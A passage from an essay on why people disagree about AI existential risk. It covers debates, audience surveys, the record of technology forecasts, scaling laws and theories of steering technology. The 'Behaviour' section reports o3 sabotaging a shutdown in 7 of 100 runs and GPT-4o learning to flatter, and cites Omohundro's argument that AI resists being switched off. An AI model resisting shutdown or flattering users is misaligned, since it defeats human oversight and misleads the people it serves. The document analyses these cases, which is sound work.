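Some disagreements are about what counts as evidence. When the models compared Andreessen with Yudkowsky, both roots concerned the quality of the argument for existential risk. Andreessen said that the argument made no testable predictions and contradicted itself, since it involved machines clever enough to destroy the world but prone to blindly following rules. Yudkowsky had described a specific way for an AI to escape. The models classified one root as factual and the other as causal. Koçak and colleagues acknowledge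 that their categories don't separate disputes about evidence from disputes about the world. A defender of the reduction claim could count these as disagreements about how to predict AI, but that would make "predictability" very broad.

Another limitation is that one host chose all the guests. Language models also did nearly all the reading. Two doctoral students accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, but they checked the arguments against the models' summaries, not the interviews, and did not check which disagreements were roots. The study may also miss unusual values. The models supplied 42.5% of the evaluative premises themselves, and a model filling a gap will presumably attribute to the speaker the view that extinction is bad. Koçak and colleagues answer that the adversarial collaboration, in which participants had weeks to bring up their values, also found that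 the dispute was mostly about causes and forecasts.

### The Munk Debate

On 22 June 2023, four scientists in Toronto debated the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. They answered one another directly, which the podcast guests mostly did not do. Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued for the motion, and LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued against it.

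LeCun and Tegmark disagreed mainly about control. In interviews that Griffiths (2023) recorded just before the debate, LeCun called AI safety "just another engineering problem". He said developers wouldn't build advanced AI if they couldn't make it safe, just as engineers gave up on nuclear-powered cars. Tegmark said that commercial pressure had already overridden such caution, and that companies and armies that kept people in charge would lose to those that didn't. But he also praised biologists for refusing to clone humans and for getting biological weapons banned. So both men thought people could turn down a dangerous technology, but they disagreed about whether companies would do it without being forced.

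Mitchell and Bengio disagreed more about predictability. Bengio told Griffiths that he didn't know when superhuman AI would arrive, and that people should start preparing whether it took three years or thirty. Mitchell said that nobody could know what AI would be like in 500 years, but she saw no evidence that it would soon be able to replace people in everything they do. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes wrote in *Munk AI debate: confusions and possible cruxes* (Byrnes, 2023) that he would try to persuade her that nobody should be 99% sure a given advance is more than thirty years away, which is a disagreement about how confident anyone can reasonably be about the date.

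LeCun and Mitchell opposed the motion for different reasons. According to a table in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (von Wendt, 2023), LeCun thought superintelligence was possible in the foreseeable future and Mitchell did not. Proof that nobody could control a superintelligence would have refuted LeCun's main argument but would not have affected most of Mitchell's.

Part of the dispute was only about words. As Byrnes pointed out, LeCun said there was no existential risk because engineers would deal with the problem, while Bengio and Tegmark wanted people to acknowledge the risk so that engineers would deal with it. Byrnes compared this to fires, which seldom spread through cities because fire departments and building rules prevent it. One person might call the danger of a great fire small because of these protections, and another might call it large and want to keep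 the fire department. Similarly, two people could agree about both the default risk and the risk after the best action and still vote differently on the Munk motion.

Byrnes also complained that the speakers kept switching between whether the risk exists and what governments should do about it. He thought the risk was very large but weakly opposed a proposed ban on large training runs.

Support for the motion barely changed, from 67% before the debate to 64% after it, although 92% of the audience had said they might change their minds. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records the result as a win for LeCun and Mitchell. The voting system failed after the debate, so the organisers collected the second vote by email, and nobody outside the organisation seems to know how many people replied. Even if a separate 1,000 people had answered each poll, chance alone would produce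 a change of at least three points about one time in six.

### An audience at Harvard

An audience at Harvard changed its views more. On 11 March 2026 Soares gave a 13-minute talk there on the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising objections such as that training on human writing may make language models easier to align. Soares also took questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared the answers that 89 people gave before and after the event.

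The median estimate of the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from about 50% to about 70%. The average rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%, because most people didn't change their answer. Of the 35 who did, 29 raised their estimates and six lowered theirs.

| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
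| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers' opinions changed most, which may help explain why short texts barely changed those of the AI experts in Field's survey. The fall among self-described experts comes from only two people, so it may mean nothing.

People answering the question had to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention", so their answers showed roughly what they expected to happen by default. Kestin and Soares didn't ask whether governments could prevent the outcome or whether developers could control a superintelligence, so the results don't show whether beliefs about control changed too. Agreement that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose only from 93% to 96%, but it had little room to rise.

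People said how confident they were in their estimates, which is a rough measure of how foreseeable they thought the outcome was. Confidence rose on average, and it tended to rise more among those whose risk estimates rose, though the correlation was modest (0.29). An hour of persuasive argument could easily have produced both changes, so the correlation doesn't show that feeling surer about the future makes people more worried.

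The results also don't show that the audience's new views were more accurate or would last. The survey was taken at the event, and some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, who was also one of the study's two authors. The audience was unusually worried before the talk, with a median estimate of 50%, compared with the 5% that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023.

### Lifland and Kapoor look for a disagreement

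The most productive exchange began in May 2025, when Kapoor debated Eli Lifland, a forecaster and co-author of *AI 2027*. According to dkalish's *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, Lifland expected that AI would soon be able to do remote work far faster than people. He conceded that Kapoor's forecast of slow change over decades was plausible, but thought it much less likely. They also disagreed about control. Kapoor expected people to keep an important role in monitoring AI and checking its work. Lifland thought that role would be brief, because AI would soon monitor AI better than people could.

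That July, Kapoor and Thomas Larsen, another co-author of *AI 2027*, attended a workshop with the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini. They spent two days looking for near-term questions on which they strongly disagreed and found none. Carlini then helped both teams write a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which Asterisk published in November 2025.

The two sides agreed on what would follow from "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, but faster and more cheaply. They also agreed that AI will be a normal technology until then. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that their framework will have failed if strong AGI arrives within ten years, but the two sides disagreed about whether it will arrive that soon. At the time, Kokotajlo's median date was 2030, Larsen's 2033 and Lifland's 2035, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected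 people to outperform AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years.

Most of this is an ordinary difference in forecasts. But Narayanan and Kapoor also said that if strong AGI arrived gradually, it would be too far ahead for anyone to reasonably foresee and plan for. *AI 2027* is a scenario about strong AGI, so on this point the two sides do disagree about predictability.

Their disagreement about control had also become more precise. Everyone who signed the statement agreed that alignment is unsolved, that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that today's systems should not run anything critical on their own. Narayanan and Kapoor expect other safeguards to help contain a misaligned system. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland expect the same for weaker systems, but expect those safeguards to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman.

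The workshop did not clearly change anyone's mind. The *AI 2027* team had moved its median dates two to four years later since April, but attributed this to events and to improvements in its forecasting model. The workshop seems mainly to have shown both groups that they agreed more about the near term than they had thought.

They also agreed on several policies, including independent audits, stronger protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. That counts somewhat against the reduction claim, because people with very different long-range beliefs wanted the same things. But these measures would be useful whichever group is right. The groups are further apart on measures that make sense under only one of the forecasts. For example, Larsen wants companies to slow down now, while Kapoor opposes restricting who can have powerful AI.

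Agreement between opponents doesn't make a forecast accurate. In the joint statement, both groups expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. By March 2026, Kestin and Soares could already cite novel contributions by AI systems to theoretical physics.

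## How well technology and AI have been forecast

People on every side of the AI dispute cite famous predictions that came true or failed, but this proves little because anyone can pick the examples that suit them. A better test of how far people can foresee technology is to score a large set of old forecasts, including the forgotten ones.

### Scoring old forecasts

Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, compared forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead with what happened. Open Philanthropy, which commissioned the work, chose 17 documents, including a 1964 RAND report and the Club of Rome's *Limits to Growth*. Mullins's team extracted 761 forecasts that were clear enough to check, and could establish what had happened for 435 of them. The team counted a forecast as correct if the event occurred within 30% of the forecast's time span on either side of the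 predicted date. For example, a 1990 forecast that something would happen in 2000 was correct if it happened between 1997 and 2003.

By that standard 152 of the 435 forecasts succeeded, or 35%. Mullins calculated that random guesses would have succeeded 21% of the time. Some methods did much better than others:

| Method | Forecasts | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Extending a trend in numbers | 80 | 48% |
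| Extending a trend described in words | 37 | 41% |
| Mathematical models | 109 | 38% |
| Scenarios and games | 133 | 30% |
| Expert opinion | 61 | 16% |

Mullins concluded that every forecasting method beats guessing. The test could not support that conclusion, because it could only have shown that a method was worse than guessing. The expert forecasts also did slightly worse than the guessing rate.

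Forecasts about population succeeded 41% of the time, forecasts about technology 37%, and forecasts about the economy 19% (17 of 91). Population is easier to forecast partly because many of the people who will be alive in 25 years have already been born. In 1980, forecasters expected 6.35 billion people in 2000, and there were about 6.1 billion.

Forecasts for more than twenty years ahead succeeded about as often (36%) as those for ten years ahead (34%). This is weak evidence that the longer forecasts were as accurate, because the rule for counting successes allows a thirty-year forecast to miss by nine years and a ten-year forecast by only three. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), an earlier study that Mullins also worked on, included short-range forecasts and found that shorter forecasts were more accurate.

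Fye and colleagues also concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, while quantitative methods are best at predicting when. This would support Yudkowsky and Soares, who claim to know the endpoint but not the path. But in Mullins's later figures, experts did worse at predicting whether something would happen. Excluding a few extreme errors, the predicted event had eventually happened for 19 of 58 expert forecasts, compared with 52 of 78 forecasts that extended a numerical trend. Nearly all those expert forecasts came from the RAND report, so neither result is safe to generalise.

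Muehlhauser, who commissioned Mullins's study, thought it hard to learn much from. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), he points out that many old forecasts are too vague to score. The 1964 forecasters expected "general immunization" against bacteria and viruses by 2000, which might mean one universal vaccine or a wider supply of ordinary ones. Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were, which matters because being right half the time is a good result for someone who claimed 50% confidence and a bad one for someone who claimed 90%. Muehlhauser also finds the comparison with random guessing unconvincing, because some forecasts are much easier than others.

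He is also cautious about the best-known research on forecasting skill, by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Most questions in Tetlock's later project, which identified the superforecasters, looked only one to six months ahead, so the superforecasters' success on them is a weak guide to how well they can predict AI in 2100.

### Computers and their uses

Forecasters have done unusually well with computers. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) reports that a panel of technologists and futurists later judged fewer than half of them good and timely forecasts, but about 80% of those on computers and communications. Hardware improved at a fairly steady rate for decades, which probably helped.

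Kurzweil relied on the same trend but did much worse at predicting what people would do with the hardware. Thirty-four volunteers judged 105 predictions he made in 1999 about life in 2019. About half their verdicts were "false" and another 15% were "weakly false", while 24% were "true" or "weakly true". They unanimously rejected five predictions, all about virtual reality, and rated his prediction that a human underclass would still exist as the most accurate. An earlier assessment of his predictions for 2009 had found them about evenly divided between right and wrong.

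Kurzweil had also predicted that most meetings and most teaching would take place remotely. This was false in 2019 but became roughly true in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic. The technology had been good enough for years, but people hadn't wanted to use it that way.

### Why some trends can be extended

Many products get cheaper by roughly the same percentage every year. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) tested how far forecasters can rely on this pattern. They collected prices for 66 technologies and kept the 53 that were clearly getting cheaper. For each past date the data allowed, they used only the previous six years of prices to forecast up to 20 years ahead. This gave them more than 6,000 forecasts to check against actual prices.

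In their model, the logarithm of the cost changes each year by a steady amount *μ* plus a random shock of typical size *K*. Someone who has seen *m* yearly changes and wants to forecast *τ* years ahead calculates

forecast log cost = log(current cost) + *μτ*

typical error = *K* √(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

The first term under the root comes from future shocks, which accumulate. The second comes from misjudging the trend. Collecting more data shrinks only the second term.

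For solar panels, Farmer and Lafond estimated *μ* = −0.10 and *K* = 0.15 from 33 yearly changes. Panels cost $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013, so the forecast for 2025 is

0.82 × e^(−0.10 × 12) = $0.25

with a typical error of

0.15 × √(12 + 144/33) = 0.61

In practice, good years tend to follow good years and bad years tend to follow bad ones, which makes the errors larger. Farmer and Lafond's correction for this raises 0.61 to about 0.82. The price should then have a 95% chance of falling between $0.05 and $1.23.

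Human Progress, a website that tracks such trends, lists the price at the end of 2025 as about $0.09, or roughly $0.065 in 2013 money. This price is inside the forecast range but only about a quarter of the central forecast. The method's estimate of its uncertainty was therefore right, but the uncertainty was large, since the top of the range is about 25 times the bottom.

Technologies that improve faster also tend to have larger shocks. The cost of DNA sequencing fell by more than half in an average year, but its yearly shocks were over five times as large as those for solar panels. If AI follows the same pattern, rapid progress will make its level in any given year harder to forecast.

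Farmer and Lafond left out 13 technologies, including nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. Their method shows how well a forecaster can extend an improvement that has already begun, but it can't predict which new technologies will start to improve.

### Forecasts that depend on what people do

Another way to forecast costs is to tie them to production. On an experience curve, the cost of a product falls by a constant percentage each time the total number ever made doubles:

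cost = *a* × (total production)^*ω*

If each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, *ω* is about −0.32. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) tested this rule on 51 products and found that it did about as well as a simple trend over time. The two performed similarly because production of most of these goods grew at a steady rate. If total production doubles every two years, the cost falls by 20% every two years, and both rules give the same forecast.

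The experience curve and the time trend give different forecasts if somebody changes the rate of production. Suppose a government buys enough solar panels to double total production in one year. The experience curve predicts that the price will fall 20% that year, while the time trend still predicts about 11%. On the experience curve, the price is both predictable and steerable, because it depends in a known way on how much people choose to make. But this holds only if production drives the price down. Lafond and colleagues note that lower prices may also increase production by leading people to buy more.

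Experience curves are less reliable for new technologies. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of equipment for making hydrogen from water, found that forecasters who agree on the percentage by which experience lowers costs can still get very different results, because they must also decide, for example, whether experience with one design counts towards the next or whether experience in one region helps another.

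Asking experts instead doesn't usually help. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) checked forecasts of energy technology costs in 2019 and found that models based on past data beat the experts (*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*). Experts may do better with questions closer to what they know. According to *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, researchers asked experts how complex a technology's design was, then used the answers to estimate how fast its cost would fall. For solar and wind power, the estimated ranges largely matched what happened.

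### Henry Adams and the year 2025

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how the American historian Henry Adams tried to extend a trend in technology to the whole of civilisation. In 1904 he proposed a "Law of Acceleration" based on the growth of coal output. He later applied it to human thought and predicted that, by 2025 at the latest, the rate of progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity".

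World coal output doubled about every ten years between 1840 and 1900, then grew about tenfold between 1900 and 2020. If it had instead kept doubling every ten years, it would have grown 4,096-fold, to more than three trillion tonnes a year, or about three times the world's known reserves.

Kurzweil's answer to cases like this is that any single technology levels off, but a new one takes over and continues the overall trend. That happened in computing, where transistors replaced vacuum tubes, but not in energy. World energy use from all sources, including oil and gas, grew only about fourteenfold between 1900 and 2020.

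Adams's larger mistake was to draw conclusions about thought, which has no obvious unit, from measurements of coal. People reason similarly when they infer a model's effect on society from its test scores.

Another reason a single breakthrough is hard to forecast is that it has no earlier data points. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, and they flew in 1903. Fusion researchers have made the opposite mistake for decades, predicting fusion power too early.

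### What scaling laws predict

AI developers have their own version of the experience curve. A scaling law relates a model's loss, the measure of how badly it predicts text, to the resources that went into training it. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted this one:

loss = 1.69 + 406/*N*^0.34 + 411/*D*^0.28

*N* is the number of adjustable values in the model and *D* is the number of pieces of text it learns from. The loss uses natural logarithms, so perplexity is e^loss. For a model with 70 billion values and 1.4 trillion pieces of text, the formula gives a loss of 1.94 and a perplexity of 6.9. Increasing both tenfold, which takes about 100 times as much computing, lowers the loss to 1.81 and the perplexity to 6.1.

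Such forecasts can be very accurate. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the computing power. It had also predicted the model's success rate on a set of programming problems. But GPT-4 unexpectedly got nearly everything right on one reasoning task where larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones.

A smooth improvement in loss can produce a sudden improvement in what a model can do. Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a task right. If it gets each step right 80% of the time, it completes the task 11% of the time. At 95% per step it succeeds 60% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 90% of the time. Someone who tracked only completed tasks would see the system go from useless to useful quite quickly.

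A scaling law also leaves out much of what determines progress, such as whether investors will pay for 100 times as much computing and when somebody will invent a better training method. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but very different abilities. An accurate forecast of the average still leaves individual cases uncertain, as with the self-driving cars in *Predictable Artificial Intelligence*.

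### Dated forecasts about AI

Early AI researchers expected progress to come much faster than it did. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. No computer beat the champion in a match until 1997.

In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third were for 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, whenever that was. Forecasters who keep predicting that it is about 20 years away as the decades pass are probably not responding much to evidence.

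Armstrong and Sotala distinguish predictions of when AI will arrive from conditional predictions, such as economist Robin Hanson's prediction that cheap, easily copied human-level AI would cause mass unemployment. Nobody can score such a prediction until its condition is met. The forecast that superintelligence would kill everyone is also conditional, so the accuracy of past forecasts of dates is little evidence for or against it.

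Recent forecasters have underestimated AI progress in mathematics. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of how well AI would do on several tests by June 2022. The best model at the time of the forecasts scored about 7% on a set of competition mathematics problems. The forecasters expected 12.7%, and the actual result was 50.3%. They slightly overestimated how often image-recognition systems would resist deliberate attempts to fool them, expecting 70.4% when the result was 66.6%.

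In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI was to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters said 2.3% and AI specialists 8.6%. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard. The logarithmic scoring rule described earlier penalizes the superforecasters 5.4 bits and the specialists 3.5, compared with 1 bit for an answer of 50%.

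One question can't show that a group forecasts badly, since events with a 2.3% chance sometimes happen. But together with Steinhardt's results, it is a reason to trust superforecasters less on how fast AI will progress. It is a weaker reason to doubt their low estimates of extinction risk, which also depend on what they think a very capable AI would do.

Surveys can be harder to score. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 76% of the 475 respondents to a survey for a 2025 panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics. They gave no date, and the field has no agreed test for AGI. Developers have since done more than scale up those approaches, so if AGI arrives soon, people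 will argue about whether scaling produced it.

Part of the panel's case is now out of date, however. Its members listed long-term planning among AI systems' shortcomings at the time, but agents now carry out software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Despite the doubts about scaling, 70% of respondents opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms were in place, according to The Decoder.

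### Behaviour, and effects on work

There are few scored forecasts of how AI systems will behave. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI with goals would resist being switched off, because it couldn't achieve its goals once it was off. In 2025 the research group Palisade gave OpenAI's model o3 some problems to work through and told it to allow itself to be shut down. The model sabotaged the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs.

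Omohundro deserves credit for describing this kind of behaviour long before it occurred, but his argument gave no way to predict that it would happen 7 times in 100, or which models would do it. Similarly, researchers had warned for years that a system rewarded for approval might learn to flatter, but OpenAI did not foresee that GPT-4o would. So people have anticipated some types of failure but have been much worse at predicting when and how often they will occur.

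Forecasts of how AI would affect work have often been wrong, even for AI that already existed. In early 2025 METR recruited 16 experienced programmers and randomly decided, for each of 246 tasks, whether they could use AI. Economists predicted that AI would cut task time by 39%, machine-learning specialists predicted 38%, and the programmers expected 24%. The programmers took 19% longer with AI. Those tools were much weaker than today's, so the result is a poor guide to how AI affects programmers now. It is better evidence about the forecasters, because they could try the tools and still got the direction wrong.

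Hinton made a similar mistake about medicine. In 2016 he said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would be better at the job within five years, or perhaps ten. Nearly a decade later, American hospitals were still struggling to hire enough radiologists. AI had become good at reading many kinds of scan, but radiologists also advise other doctors, carry out procedures and take responsibility for the diagnosis. Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI's effects lag well behind its capabilities fits both cases.

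### The dates people give now

Current forecasts of very capable AI differ by decades, partly because of how the question is worded. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the researchers surveyed gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When asked about every occupation instead, they gave a date of 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two answers should have been much closer. The date for tasks had also moved 13 years earlier since the previous year's survey, when it was 2060.

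The Forecasting Research Institute polled a panel in April and May 2026 for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, asking when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047.

*AI 2027* predicts something similar much sooner, though its authors have since moved their dates in both directions. By November 2025 they had pushed their median dates for strong AGI back by two to four years, to between 2030 and 2035. In the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, on 10 November 2026, they moved their dates sharply earlier. They now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before this update, even the author who expected it soonest gave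 it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

Replacing AI researchers is a narrower achievement than beating professionals in every office job, which explains some but not all of the gap between 2027 and 2050. The project also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, a milestone at least as demanding as the panel's. The panel evidently expects obstacles that the project thinks automated researchers would overcome quickly.

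Good forecasters change their forecasts in response to news, but dates that move several years later and then several years earlier within about 19 months were never precise to within a year or two. A company that planned its safety work around the 2025 dates would now have much less time than it had expected.

The project's main new evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one company. METR had published such an estimate five days earlier, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. With access to the company's internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of this speedup probably came from AI helping with the research.

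An acceleration like this can make a forecast that extends the old trend badly wrong. Suppose some measure of ability had been doubling every six months and now doubles every three. In two years it will grow 256-fold instead of 16-fold, so the forecast will be too low by a factor of 16. Extending the new rate is also risky, because nobody knows whether it will last, rise further, or fall when research meets a new obstacle.

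METR's estimate covers one company and tasks with clear goals, so it may not apply to open-ended research, where Kapoor and colleagues expect slower progress. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could accelerate other developers, so outsiders can check only part of the reasoning. Even so, the estimate comes from people who could see the internal data, and it is strong evidence against forecasts that assume AI will keep improving at its earlier pace.

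### Which way the errors ran

Mullins reports that predicted dates were about as likely to be too early as too late, and so do Fye and colleagues. This would suggest that people can't correct forecasts by shifting them all in one direction. But Mullins could calculate this only for the 236 of 423 forecasts whose events had happened. An invention that was predicted for 1990 and still doesn't exist was forecast decades too early, but the calculation leaves it out. So the forecasters in that sample probably expected things too early more often than too late.

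Forecasts of technology costs have been both too optimistic and too pessimistic. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies tended to improve slightly more slowly than predicted in forecasts more than 11 years ahead. But Meng and colleagues found that every method they tested had underestimated progress in almost all the energy technologies. For decades, people expected human-level machines too early, then they badly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics after 2021. They also often expected AI to affect jobs more and sooner than it did.

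AI forecasts have been wrong in both directions, so they can't be corrected just by adding or subtracting a few years. The failure of earlier short timelines is not enough reason to dismiss new ones, because AI has beaten forecasts of its progress in mathematics. Those results do not by themselves show that rapid upheaval is coming, since AI has not replaced radiologists as predicted.

The record supports fairly confident forecasts of some AI capabilities a year or two ahead, as long as developers keep using similar methods and spending keeps growing. It also supports preparing for known types of failure in how AI systems behave, but not expecting to know when they will appear. Cowen's agnosticism is most reasonable about effects on society, where even well-informed people have misjudged the next few years. None of these forecasts resembles a prediction of what a superintelligence would do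 to humanity, so the case for or against extinction has to rest on arguments about how such a system would work.

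## What history says about steering a technology

People who argue about whether anyone can steer AI often appeal to history, but the historical evidence is as mixed as the record of forecasts. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that when people have the power to change a technology, they rarely know enough to use that power well.

### Collingridge's dilemma

When a technology is new, a modest rule or design change can alter it a great deal, but nobody knows its harms well enough to say which change to make. Later the harms become clear, but by then companies, jobs and habits depend on the technology. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* quotes Collingridge's conclusion that at this point "control has become costly and slow". For example, scientists worked out in the 1950s that car exhaust was causing smog in Los Angeles, but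 by then the city already depended on driving.

So as a technology ages, its effects become more predictable and less steerable. The earlier example of the two levers shows what this does to the value of acting. If either lever moves the risk by *L*, and the clue about which one to pull is right with probability *q*, then

average reduction in risk = *L*(2*q* − 1)

Some invented figures show how this might change over time:

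| Stage | Clue is right | Force of the levers (*L*) | Average reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 55% | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| Middle | 80% | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Late | 98% | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The best time to act is in the middle stage of a technology's development, while the evidence is still fairly uncertain. Anyone who waits for near-certainty will wait too long. A technology that changes very quickly may pass through this stage in months, before a legislature can respond.

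Genus and Stirling complain that people cite Collingridge's dilemma much more often than his remedies for it. He wanted people to make decisions that they could correct quickly and cheaply, which meant keeping several options open, preferring small units to huge ones, and continuing to look for mistakes after a technology is in use. He treated long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on special infrastructure as warning signs, and he found all four in nuclear power.

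In the first version of the two-lever example, acting early left a risk of 0.30, and waiting while the levers weakened left 0.32. If someone acts early but keeps the decision fully reversible, they can switch levers when the better clue arrives, and the risk falls to 0.14. This works only if nothing irreversible happens in the meantime.

The mathematician John von Neumann had given similar advice in 1955. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) quotes his view that the only safeguard is "a long sequence of small, correct decisions". Ball, Narayanan and Kapoor could all accept that view, but Yudkowsky could not, because he thinks one wrong decision about superintelligence would end the sequence.

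By Collingridge's standards, AI is a mixed case. Data centres are large, expensive and specialised. But a company can withdraw a model from its own servers within hours, far quicker than closing a power station, though it can't withdraw copies that other people have already downloaded.

Collingridge also described what he called the hedging circle. Power companies expected demand to grow and built extra stations to be safe. Customers then used more electricity because supply was plentiful, so the forecast looked accurate partly because companies had acted on it. Forecasts of demand for AI could come true in the same way.

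*Social Control of Technological Risks* compares the dilemma with about forty years of experience, mostly with environmental and safety risks. It rejects the extreme version, in which control always comes too early or too late. A new factory may use an unfamiliar process, but chemists understand its smoke, so regulators needn't wait to learn what the smoke does. In aviation and nuclear power, nobody can foresee every way an accident could happen. Accidents are still rare because the operators are few and well trained, agree that accidents would be terrible, and build in several layers of protection.

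So strong control can make up for limited foresight. The aviation example is less encouraging for AI than it looks, though, because engineers learned a great deal from crashes that didn't endanger the rest of the world. The same article lists AI among technologies that are hard to manage because one name covers many different things. A law aimed at "AI" may apply to harmless systems and miss dangerous ones.

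### How competition can choose for everyone

Few historians defend technological determinism, the view that human choices hardly alter the course of technology. Allan Dafoe, who leads frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, thinks historians dismissed it too quickly. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he offered an explanation of how it could be true without technology having a will of its own.

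Dafoe writes that technology opens the door and "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". Suppose a new technology makes any country that adopts it richer or better armed. Each country is free to ignore it, but once one adopts it, the others must follow or risk losing land, trade and influence to that country. Eventually the technology is everywhere, even if most people would have preferred a world without it.

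Dafoe's main example is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who restricted firearms and kept most foreigners out for more than two centuries. According to Dafoe, they gathered the gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and cannon and demanded trade. The shogunate fell within about 15 years, and Japan then industrialised very quickly. Dafoe overstates when he says Japan lost the technology of firearms, since many villagers kept guns to protect their crops. But after Perry arrived, Japan clearly could no longer stay as it was.

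Milner and Solstad similarly argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that competition between states makes leaders more willing to speed up the adoption of technology in general, because those leaders fear attack or coercion. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people could gradually lose influence to AI, cites the related argument that competition pushes states to adopt whatever makes them stronger, even if their people end up worse off.

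Dafoe's account also helps explain why scholars disagree. Those who study how a particular bicycle or aeroplane came about find arguments, dead ends and designs that might have won, while those who study several centuries find steady trends that no one seems to have chosen. He compares the first group to scientists who study ripples, which are caused by wind and thrown stones, and the second to scientists who study tides, which are caused by the Moon.

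The main weakness of this account is that it includes little about time. Japan's policy lasted more than two centuries before it failed. A safety advocate who wants twenty years to work on alignment could accept Dafoe's theory and still ask for them. But the theory gives her a reason to worry about how soon a rival would arrive, which for AI could be within months.

Competition also doesn't settle everything about a technology. Countries may all need electricity to keep up, but several kinds of power station can supply it. And if every government races because it expects the others to, the belief that nobody can stop may itself keep them racing. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) quotes the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen as saying that influential people's belief in determinism "has real consequences"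 even if it is false. Dotson (2015), in *Technological Determinism and Permissionless Innovation as Technocratic Governing Mentalities*, treats that belief as an obstacle to democratic control of technology. Dafoe answers that encouraging reformers to waste effort where the system will push back also does harm.

boyd (2024), in *Resisting Deterministic Thinking*, takes a position between these. She argues that a new technology or law makes some futures more likely and others less likely, without fixing any of them. That is close to the definition of steerability used here, and it turns a philosophical dispute into a question of how much a given action changes the odds.

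The word "determinism" can also leave it unclear whether a belief is about predictability or steerability. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares MIRI's *The Problem*, Andreessen's manifesto and a research statement from DAIR, an institute that studies AI's present harms, and concludes that all three treat AI's course as predetermined. But MIRI wants governments to stop superintelligence, Andreessen calls the future open, and DAIR thinks that people can reshape or refuse AI. MIRI and Andreessen are confident about what AI will do if people build it, which is a belief about predictability, but neither thinks that people have no choice about building it.

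### Five attempts to steer

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them now. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without the weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections. In return, they were promised help with civilian nuclear power, and the nuclear powers promised to work towards disarmament. The United States also protected its allies and pressed some of them to give up their programmes. States abandoned most of the roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they began or considered, according to *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), an essay by the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas.

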